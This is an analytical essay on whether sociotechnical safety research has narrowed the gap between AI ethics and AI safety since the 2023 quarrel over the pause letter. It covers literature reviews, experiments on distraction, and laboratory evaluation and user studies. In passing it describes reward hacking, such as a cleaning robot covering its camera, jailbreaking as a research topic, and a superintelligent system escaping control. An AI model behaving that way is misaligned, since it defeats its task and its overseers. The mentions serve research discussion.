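# Did sociotechnical safety work narrow the divide between AI ethics and AI safety after 2023?

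## What was the divide in 2023, and what would count as narrowing it?

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research into the harms of artificial intelligence. AI ethics covers fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems, mostly those already in use. AI safety covers keeping AI systems reliable, aligned with what people intend and under human control. It includes work on catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control over AI. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the emergence of both fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations began to adopt AI systems, though both have older roots in the ethics of technology and in safety engineering. In 2023 members of the two fields argued publicly over which risks deserved attention. Some scholars proposed a "sociotechnical" approach to safety, which studies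 AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. Whether the fields have since drawn closer, and whether that approach contributed, depends a good deal on what "closer" means.

### The two fields

A typical question in AI ethics is whether a bank's software gives a woman a lower credit limit than a man with identical qualifications, an example Vox used in August 2022. A researcher would compare the limits, look for the source of any gap in the software's training data, and ask who is responsible for the result and how the woman can appeal. A typical question in AI safety is whether a system that learns from rewards will find a way to collect them without doing its task. A cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera shows no mess can earn them by covering the camera. Researchers call this reward hacking, one of five problems in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in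 AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit that paper with turning philosophers' worries about superintelligent machines into a technical agenda.

They also describe how the two fields diagnose failures differently. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, so they look for ways to correct or constrain the system. Ethics researchers tend to trace it to the society that produced the system and to the inequalities in that society's records, so they ask whose interests the objective served. Each diagnosis leads to a complaint about the other field. Ethics researchers hold that attention to improbable catastrophes takes talent and money away from people whom AI is harming now, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. The complaint from the engineering side, the scoping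 argument, is that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" often lack the detail needed to change a model or its training.

AI ethics has two main conferences, both dating from 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own, and much of its research first appears as preprints and blog posts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) therefore draws its safety literature from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Any count of safety papers, and so any comparison of the two fields that uses one, depends on which sources the researcher includes.

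Funding is harder to trace. Universities and large AI companies employ people in both fields, though Vox reported that fewer companies had teams working on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems do what people want. Roytburg and Miller say AI safety has been heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats preventing human extinction as a moral priority. The Future of Life Institute, which started the quarrel of 2023, received about €3.5 million from the Musk Foundation in 2021, its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Corporate employment also constrained people in AI ethics. Meredith Whittaker, a former AI ethics researcher at Google, joked in 2020 that she had an AI ethics joke but that PR, legal and the Department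 of Defense had to approve it first. This evidence is too incomplete to show how either field was funded, but it does explain why each side could suspect the other of serving its funders.

### The quarrel

In August 2022, a Vox article was already describing two camps that sometimes "stridently dislike each other". Ethics researchers accused alignment researchers of ignoring real problems in favour of imagined ones, and many alignment researchers regarded ethics work at the big companies as public relations.

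The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* brought the dispute to a wide public in March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree, and outside experts to audit a shared set of safety protocols. Their worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". The first footnote listed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* alongside "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had warned about ever larger language models.

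All four objected, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded, published their reply on 31 March (DAIR, 2023). They attributed the letter's hypothetical risks to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future and that they called dangerous. They wrote that the signatories had addressed none of the harms already under way, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

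The two texts were closer on remedies than their tone suggests. The four agreed with the letter's proposal for watermarks and provenance systems, which help people tell real media from synthetic, and pointed out that they had proposed the same in 2021. The letter's signatories also wanted auditing and legal liability for harm, while the four wanted regulation that would force companies to document their training data and answer for what their products do. The two groups disagreed about which harms came first and who should decide. The four thought that people such as gig workers, artists and migrants facing automated border controls should be heard, as well as experts.

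On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement did not mention any present harm from AI. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), however, its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of addressing both immediate risks, such as misinformation, and the threat to human existence.

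In June, a *Nature* editorial urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered that people can worry about two things at once, and that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Both men had a stake, since Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price had been its academic director. Their rule is a good reason to keep considering catastrophic risk, but it doesn't settle how to divide limited money and public attention, which was what the distraction argument was about. Wallach (2023), in *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical A.I. principles*, had already attributed much of the anger to fear that money and attention would be diverted, and warned that companies would find it easier to brush ethics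 aside if their critics fought one another.

### The sociotechnical proposal

That summer Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published an essay in *Science* that proposed a way to bridge the divide. According to the abstract, reproduced on the Social Science Research Council's page *AI safety on whose terms?*, large AI companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems, and the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda for safety could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI.

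A sociotechnical approach means studying a technology together with the people, organisations and institutions that build it, use it and are affected by it. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes it as placing the risks of a technical system within the wider systems it belongs to. For example, a hospital might buy software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A technical test compares the ranking with doctors' judgements on old records, and the software may pass. In a sociotechnical study, researchers also observe how the software is used on the ward. They may find problems that a test of the software alone would miss: tired nurses stop questioning the ranking at night, patients who speak little English give shorter answers and drop down the list, or nobody has the authority to switch the software off when it fails.

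The same reasoning applies to catastrophic risk. Whether a model that can help someone make a weapon leads to an attack depends on who has access, what else that person needs and who is watching. The proposal is attractive as a bridge because it gives both fields one method for very different harms. But "only" is a strong word. Researchers can find reward hacking by testing a system in a laboratory, without studying how people use it, so the claim is most convincing if it means that technical work is insufficient by itself.

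Nelson wanted the term "AI safety" to cover more, and some people objected. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called it absurd to put the survival of civilisation and the diversity of generated pictures under one heading. He has a point about the label, since a broader term can hide differences in severity. His objection is a weaker argument against the sociotechnical method, because a researcher can study both problems in their social setting and still report them separately.

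### Four things that could narrow

"The divide" can refer to several separations, and one can narrow without the others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging problems, bridging communities and bridging worldviews. These correspond roughly to the subjects researchers study, the people they work with and the priorities they state. Institutions' remits should be considered separately, because a government can widen an agency's duties without researchers changing what they do.

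| What could narrow | What would show it | What would be too little |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects studied | Researchers in one field take up problems from the other, in a form the other field can use | The same word, such as "transparency", in both literatures |
| Collaboration between people | A growing share of papers and projects with members of both fields | A joint event that leads to no further work |
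| Remits of institutions | A body takes on both discrimination and catastrophic misuse, with staff and tests for each | Broad wording in a founding document |
| Stated priorities | Members of both fields rank risks more alike than they used to | A polite sentence about the other side's concerns |

Jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to ignore its restrictions, shows how the first row can change without the second. It was long a topic for safety researchers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that it now appears in the AI ethics literature as well. But an ethics group could publish on jailbreaking for years without writing a paper with anyone from AI safety. Even when both fields study the same subject, work in one may do little for the other because they can ask different questions. Both study why AI systems are hard to understand, for example, but ethics researchers often ask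 whether a person turned down by a system gets an explanation she can act on, while safety researchers more often examine a model's internal workings in order to monitor and control it.

The two camps can also be in conflict even when a single remit covers the concerns of both. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Nelson led, appeared in 2022 and treated discrimination and bias as part of safety, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes. Vox found the two camps at odds that same year, and a few months after the Blueprint appeared, their researchers were fighting in public. Similarly, the pause letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, whose authors rejected the order of concerns that the citation was meant to support.

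Narrowing the divide is not necessarily an improvement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that separate communities can pursue separate lines of inquiry, and that forcing a synthesis might dilute both.

### Narrowing, and its cause

Showing that the divide narrowed requires the same measurement at two dates, at least one of them before 2023. Roytburg and Miller's finding that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field pools papers from 2020 to 2025, so it can't show whether the share changed. A yearly series is more useful, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's papers from FAccT and AIES go back to 2018, five years before the quarrel. The baseline should also include the contact that already existed. Price and Connelly say that Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had tried to include both short-term and long-term concerns since it opened in 2016. Tempers were at their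 worst in the spring of 2023, so almost any later evidence will look like an improvement if the comparison starts there.

Showing that sociotechnical work narrowed the divide takes more than showing that the divide narrowed. Such work was not new in 2023. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had already set out "sociotechnical commitments" for building safe systems, and Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* traces a long history of the approach in safety engineering. Its existence did not prevent the quarrel. If it made a difference afterwards, that is probably because more people, or more influential people, took it up, and the change in the divide should have come after they did.

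There should also be evidence that sociotechnical work led to any narrowing. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) records a November 2023 meeting at Stanford, which Lazar helped to organise, to put safety researchers in conversation with researchers on fairness and accountability. The meeting is evidence of contact, but to count as a cause of lasting collaboration it would need to have led to results such as papers by people who met there, or a laboratory changing its tests because of what its staff heard.

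Change counts as an effect of sociotechnical work only if it would not have happened without that work, so other explanations need ruling out too. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, both fields had reason to study the same large language models, and that alone might have made their subjects converge. A minister can widen an institute's remit to win votes, and a shared political opponent can bring together people who still disagree about method.

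## Was the split overstated from the start?

If press coverage and social media exaggerated the divide between the two fields in 2023, any apparent narrowing since then is partly a correction of that exaggeration. Several researchers argue that the divide was exaggerated. Some say that opinions on AI never fell into two camps, others that AI safety was never mainly about catastrophe, and others that worrying about extinction doesn't reduce concern about discrimination. They are partly right, because the two fields' concerns were more compatible than the quarrel suggested. But the evidence for this compatibility doesn't show much about whether members of the two fields worked together, and some of it confirms that they had little contact.

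### More than two camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call the two-camp picture a "false binary". In the stereotypes they describe, the ethics researcher cares about social harms and dismisses recent progress as hype, while the alignment researcher fears extinction and believes the hype. They argue that people disagree about many more questions, such as whether AI will soon be able to do most of the useful work that humans do, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and whether openly released models are dangerous. Someone who fears losing control of AI and also thinks the companies building it are too powerful fits neither stereotype. The two-camp picture also leaves out whole groups, such as security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and "e/acc", a movement that wants AI development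 to go faster.

Their advice draws on research into political conflict, which links escalation to the sorting of opinions into two exclusive groups. They want more "surprising validators", people who openly agree with the other side or disagree with their own. For example, an alignment researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss any harm short of extinction, and an ethics researcher might grant that some recent advances are real. They suggest that institutions should have separate teams for different concerns. They also recommend collaboration across disciplines, citing the effort to build a field of sociotechnical AI safety as an example. They would rather test factual disputes than argue about them, and they favour citizens' assemblies and similar processes so that no single community decides for everyone.

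The claim that views are plural is convincing, but there is little evidence of how common each combination of views was. Bristow and colleagues reproduce maps of opinion by individual writers, at least one of which first appeared on social media, and they know of no comprehensive map. They also say that the media overstate the conflict, but they do not measure it. They concede that positions on their various questions may correlate with the divide. The strength of that correlation matters because people can hold many different opinions and still form two opposing camps, as voters do in a two-party country. Surveys of researchers are better evidence on this point than any list of possible positions.

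Bristow and colleagues also describe differences they consider real. Alignment researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this is negligibly likely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. The two groups also tend to hold different values. Alignment work mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas ethics work gives priority to those who are worst off now. There was still evidence of hostility in September 2024, well over a year after the pause letter, when Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals and did not name the people who had commented on the document because the topic was so sensitive.

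### How broad AI safety was

The case that AI safety was always about more than catastrophe rests mainly on a review of the field's publications. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, on 1 November 2023. A paper qualified if its title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term related to a stage of a system's life, such as design, training or removal. The search produced 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential works added another 117. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

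Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight groups by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, the errors and unusual cases in data that can make models fail. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including work on opaque models and privacy, and the third with systems whose designers had misunderstood their purpose. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", covered systems that modify themselves or tamper with their own rewards, and included the papers directly about existential risk. Most of the work was practical, and the largest category by method was papers that developed and tested algorithms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that this breadth challenges the habit of equating AI safety with existential risk. They see the field as a continuation of safety engineering in areas such as aviation and nuclear power.

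The review's definition of safety partly produced this result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and a paper about a classifier that tolerates mislabelled photographs will probably contain it even if its authors have no connection with the AI safety community. Requiring a safety motive removes some of these papers but lets in any work on reliability that gives safety as a reason. The review also includes few preprints and nothing from the websites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps. Their review establishes that a broad peer-reviewed literature on safe AI existed by the autumn of 2023, but it cannot show what share of their effort self-described AI safety researchers gave to catastrophic risk.

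This kind of breadth does not bring AI safety much closer to AI ethics either. The search terms did not include "fair", "bias" or "discrimination", and a model that copes well with noisy data can still give women lower credit limits. The largest cluster of terms in the abstracts concerned people and society, including trust and accountability, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh interpret it as showing the motives behind the research. Researchers in the two fields could have the same motives and still study different subjects. A later mapping of about 3,550 papers compares the two literatures directly, which is necessary to find out how much their subjects overlap.

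In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that guides what they do. They think many AI safety researchers would accept a simple definition of AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Much work on bias and privacy counts under this "Safety Conception". In practice, they argue, researchers often follow a "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field to very large harms from future systems. They cite a 2021 paper by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI that defined the field with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". They also cite the AI Alignment Forum, which, according to its welcome page, exists foremost because misaligned, powerful AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced.

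This evidence consists of selected statements, so it can't show how common the narrow conception was, but it comes from the community that the review of 383 papers mostly missed. The two findings are compatible, because a large engineering literature on reliability could exist alongside a smaller, more visible community whose members defined their work by catastrophe. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) gives an earlier description of AI safety that fits the smaller community. It describes a young research community that formed around the fear that AI could endanger humans and society, partly because of long-standing worries about a "technological singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence.

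Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field should adopt the broad definition. They point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text they learned from contained such material, so it makes little sense to assign one problem to ethics and the other to safety. They recommend that researchers on both kinds of harm publish in the same places, that laboratories stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders and researchers rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent. The last rule is easy to accept, but it is hard to apply because the two sides quarrelled over that ranking. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophe will turn out to deserve no special priority, and many people in AI safety would disagree.

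Even their broad definition excludes much AI ethics research on power and legitimacy, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on transparency as valuable in itself, because that research does not aim to reduce harm. A woman whom a bank's software treated unfairly may still want an explanation after the bank has fixed the model for future customers. Merging the fields under the heading of safety would therefore include some of the concerns of AI ethics but marginalize others.

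Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are right that safety engineering came before the worry about superintelligence, but the word "always" is also a problem because the engineers' definition of safety had no obvious place for discrimination either. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from safety science, the discipline behind industrial safety standards, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. By that standard, human extinction and systemic injustice are both additions to the meaning of "safety". Fearnley and Habli attribute the widening largely to changes in the technology, since AI systems can cause kinds of harm that a simpler machine could not.

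### Whether the concerns compete

The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and makes technology executives prominent in the debate, and that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether each effect occurred, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it drew attention away from present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the faster development that followed increased fears of extinction. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from current harms.

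Bristow and colleagues list several ways in which companies gain from talk of existential risk. It makes their products sound powerful, helps them recruit, and lets them call for rules on hypothetical systems while avoiding rules on the ones they already sell. This gives ethics researchers good reason for suspicion, but a company can benefit from an argument without the argument having diverted anyone. The suspicion also reached Parliament. The House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*

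In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one step in the distraction argument with three online experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third 4,800 in the United States. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

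The table gives the estimated effect of the existential headlines. The figures in brackets are P values adjusted for the many hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant. A dash means the article gives no figure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
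| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Falls in the last three rows would be evidence that reading about extinction distracted people, but only one figure fell, by 0.42 points in Study 2. That drop just missed significance after adjustment, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. In Study 1, the existential headlines even raised people's estimate of AI's capability to do immediate harm. Participants in Study 3 also thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi write in the article that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which describes these results better than the flat denial in their title.

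The design also left out the kind of competition that worries ethics researchers most. Participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a foundation that spends a million pounds on preventing extinction can't spend the same million on discrimination. Everyone in the existential group read the same five headlines, so the experiment could not show whether an editor who runs a story about extinction drops one about biased software. A survey of the public also doesn't measure whom ministers invite to meetings or which specialists a regulator hires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, takes the experiments as evidence against simple distraction in individual minds but likewise treats agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. To answer them, researchers would need records such as grants and hearing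 agendas from before and after the spring of 2023.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a theoretical reason why the concerns of AI ethics and AI safety might not compete. She distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or permanent decline. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system escaping control. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These smaller disruptions are mostly familiar from AI ethics: manipulation, disinformation, discrimination, surveillance and the displacement of workers.

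For example, AI-generated falsehoods might weaken trust in elections while automation puts many people out of work and mass surveillance turns citizens against their government. A financial crisis or cyberattack that a healthier society would survive might then bring down institutions that depend on one another. If this can happen, a researcher who reduces disinformation today is also reducing existential risk. Kasirzadeh offers this as a way to reconcile views that seem incompatible. In a 2023 interview that she cites, Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about existential risk, said his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some of Gebru's concerns could be existentially serious too.

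Kasirzadeh's argument shows that accumulating disruptions could lead to catastrophe, but not how probable that is. Whether disruptions accumulate or societies recover is an empirical question, and she leaves the setting of critical thresholds to further work. Someone who thinks the decisive route is much more likely can accept everything she says and still want most of the money to go to controlling advanced systems. The argument may also appeal less to people in AI ethics than it first seems. An unfair credit decision wrongs the applicant even if civilisation is in no danger, and basing concern about it on the risk of extinction could make the wrong to the applicant look secondary.

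The separation between AI ethics and AI safety was visible by 2022, before the quarrel, and so was at least one argument for overcoming it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that short-term harms from existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse, and presented this as a bridge between "two seemingly distinct areas of study". In 2023, the two sides perhaps lacked the habit of reading each other's work more than they lacked a theory that reconciled their concerns.

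### Whether there was ever one field

Emily Bender, one of the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors, rejected the idea of a split for a different reason. In July 2023, after two journalists had asked her about the apparent schism between AI safety and AI ethics, she published a post called "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". In its opening, which OODA Loop reproduces, she argued that a schism breaks apart something that was once whole, and that the two fields never were. She contrasted people making noise about "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'" with people documenting the harm that automation was actually doing. Unlike Bristow and colleagues, who think the two-camp picture exaggerates the distance between the fields, Bender thinks it understates that distance by treating them as two halves of one conversation.

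The fields' origins support her view. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics research grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the study of how science and society shape each other. Alignment has its roots in mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, and many people now working on it came to it out of concern about existential risk. In many cases the two communities had had no substantive contact. "Split" is therefore a poor word for the situation in 2023, and any later cooperation would be new rather than a return to an earlier unity.

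But separate origins do not settle whether two fields can learn from each other. On that question, Bender was judging the quality of AI safety work. Bristow and colleagues cite her post as an example of the view that alignment research contains nothing of value. They believe that people who reject bridge-building are a minority, though they give no figures. Showing that the two fields' concerns are compatible does not answer people who see no value in alignment research, because their objection is not that the concerns conflict.

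## What did sociotechnical safety research at the laboratories do?

While people outside the AI companies argued over whether AI ethics and AI safety had anything to offer each other, some researchers inside them looked for a way to test for the harms that concerned each field. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed one that October in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, which covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. All thirteen worked at Google DeepMind, and they cited Lazar and Nelson's essay from that summer. Company researchers have an advantage over academics because their employer can change a model or hold it back in response to their findings. Whether the companies did so matters more to the case for sociotechnical safety than how much they published.

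### Three layers of testing

Weidinger and colleagues sort tests into three layers by what they examine. Capability tests examine the system itself, including its answers, training data and output filters. Human interaction tests examine how the system affects the people who use it and whether it works equally well for different groups. Systemic impact tests look for effects on society, the economy or the natural environment. Each layer adds context missing from the previous one, but testers can work on all three at once.

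The reasoning comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to check each part of a plant for ways it could fail and treat the combined results as an assessment of the whole plant. That works badly where people and software interact freely, because their interaction can cause an accident even when every part does its job. Testing a language model alone is like checking only one part of the plant.

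Misinformation shows how the layers differ. At the capability layer, a tester can ask the model a fixed set of questions and count the false answers. TruthfulQA does this to measure how often a model repeats falsehoods learned from human writing. Other tests measure the share of a model's statements that identified sources support. But accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether people will be misled, because a real photograph with a false caption can mislead many people, while few would believe a generated video of a cat scuba diving.

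Researchers have to study people to find out whether they are deceived. At the human interaction layer, they might ask participants to pick out the false items from a set of true and false ones, or measure participants' beliefs before and after a conversation with the model. Such experiments can also show that a remedy backfires. Earlier research suggests that labelling some items as fake can make people more willing to believe unlabelled ones, which matters for any company planning to label AI-generated pictures.

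At the systemic layer, researchers study whole populations. They could survey public trust in the news before and after a model is widely adopted, or estimate how much false synthetic material a representative sample of people sees. Comparing places with different access to a system can help show whether the system caused a change. One team used this method on activity at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to study how a generative system affected a public store of human knowledge.

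The three measurements can give conflicting results, so a company that measured only errors could report an improvement even though its users had come to hold more false beliefs. This could happen if a new model made half as many errors as the old one but its users stopped checking what it told them.

Weidinger and colleagues want to test for harms that concern both AI ethics and AI safety, including stereotyped pictures of nurses, low pay for data workers, cyberattacks, and instructions for making a new biological hazard. They wrote that advances in generative AI were forcing the two research communities together and that their approach could help coordinate the work. This is plausible for methods, because an experiment on whether people follow a model's advice has much the same design whether the advice concerns a diet or a dangerous chemical.

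But the framework doesn't settle how much to spend on each harm, or how bad a result must be before a company holds a model back. Weidinger and colleagues leave such thresholds to expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected. That is defensible for thirteen employees of one company, but the two fields had quarrelled about priorities. Under the framework, developers have the main duty to test capability, application builders are best placed to test human interaction, and governments and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic impact. A company could therefore accept the whole framework and still leave the study of systemic impact largely to others.

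### What the existing tests covered

Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety tests of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of, and sorted them by harm, layer and medium. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, this time systematically searching academic databases, policy organisations' websites and the companies' own documentation. The second survey improves on the first but isn't an independent check on it, because the teams overlapped heavily. Rauh and colleagues presented their survey at AIES, which put a company's safety research in front of an AI ethics audience.

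| | First survey (2023) | Second survey (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest tests included | 10 October 2023 | 15 December 2023 |
| Tests of unfair representation (second survey: and toxicity) | 83 | 95, out of more than 200 tests in all |
| Share of those that link gender with occupation | 17% | 23% |
| Tests of audio output | 4 | 4 |
| Tests of video output | 0 | 0 |
| Harms with the thinnest coverage | Private or dangerous information; human autonomy; socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use; human autonomy; socioeconomic and environmental harm |

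Three-quarters of the tests in the first survey examined text. In both surveys, most tests covered only the capability layer, and few examined how people interact with a system or its wider effects. The second survey found more tests of interaction and wider effects for harms to human autonomy and for socioeconomic and environmental harms than for other subjects, though neither area had many tests of any kind.

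By these counts, hateful content and stereotypes, both old subjects in AI ethics, accounted for a large part of the published tests in 2023, while malicious use was poorly covered. This suggests that concern about catastrophe had not displaced other subjects in safety testing. The number of tests is little evidence of their quality, though. Rauh and colleagues trace several of the bias tests to Winogender and Winobias, which researchers built to check whether software links a pronoun to the right noun in a sentence. Developers then reused them as general measures of bias, and others copied the idea for images. As a result, many tests measured whether a model associates nurses with women, and far fewer covered age, disability, religion or social class.

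Both surveys describe the end of 2023. A later review, *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), still found few tests that lasted longer than a single exchange. Most of the longer tests were designed around a user maliciously trying to break the model's rules. Such tests are a reasonable way to look for misuse, but they would miss what happens to a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night with no intention of attacking it.

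Google DeepMind combined the two kinds of concern in its own procedures. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes how DeepMind staff decide what to measure, with guidance from a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) Having both councils guide one testing process is a modest form of bridging, short of the merger that Harding and Kirk-Giannini would later recommend. The paper also lists significant gaps, including tests in languages other than English and tests that take account of culture.

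### Studies of people using the models

Companies that run chatbots have records of how people use them, which outsiders can't easily access. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers used an automated method designed to protect users' privacy to look for "disempowerment", broadly the ways relying on a model might weaken a person's grip on reality or control over their decisions.

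About one conversation in 300 had signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and roughly one in 1,300 had severe potential for "reality distortion", meaning that it could distort the user's view of reality. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user and 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Technical subjects such as software development made up about 40% of use but carried hardly any of the risk, while the riskier subjects made up a smaller share. A safety test built from typical requests would therefore consist largely of the conversations least likely to go wrong.

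Most of these figures describe the potential for disempowerment. The researchers counted actual cases separately and found them less common. Even those cases come from transcripts, which don't show what users did after the conversation or how they would have fared without the chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues had warned that what they call passive monitoring can reveal patterns in real use but rarely isolates a cause.

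OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a design better suited to finding causes, a randomised controlled trial, for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Such a trial assigns participants to groups by chance, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the conditions of use. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and "problematic use", which covers signs of addiction such as preoccupation and withdrawal. These measures describe users rather than the model's answers, so the trial belongs to the human interaction layer. MIT researchers helped plan, run and analyse the trial, which gives some protection against OpenAI interpreting its own data too favourably, although OpenAI's staff also took part at every stage.

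In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) The company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and updated ChatGPT's default model. It claimed, based on its own measurements, that responses falling short of its own standards had dropped by 65–80%. A year later, it had consulted more than 80 additional clinicians on a new benchmark. It reported that newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

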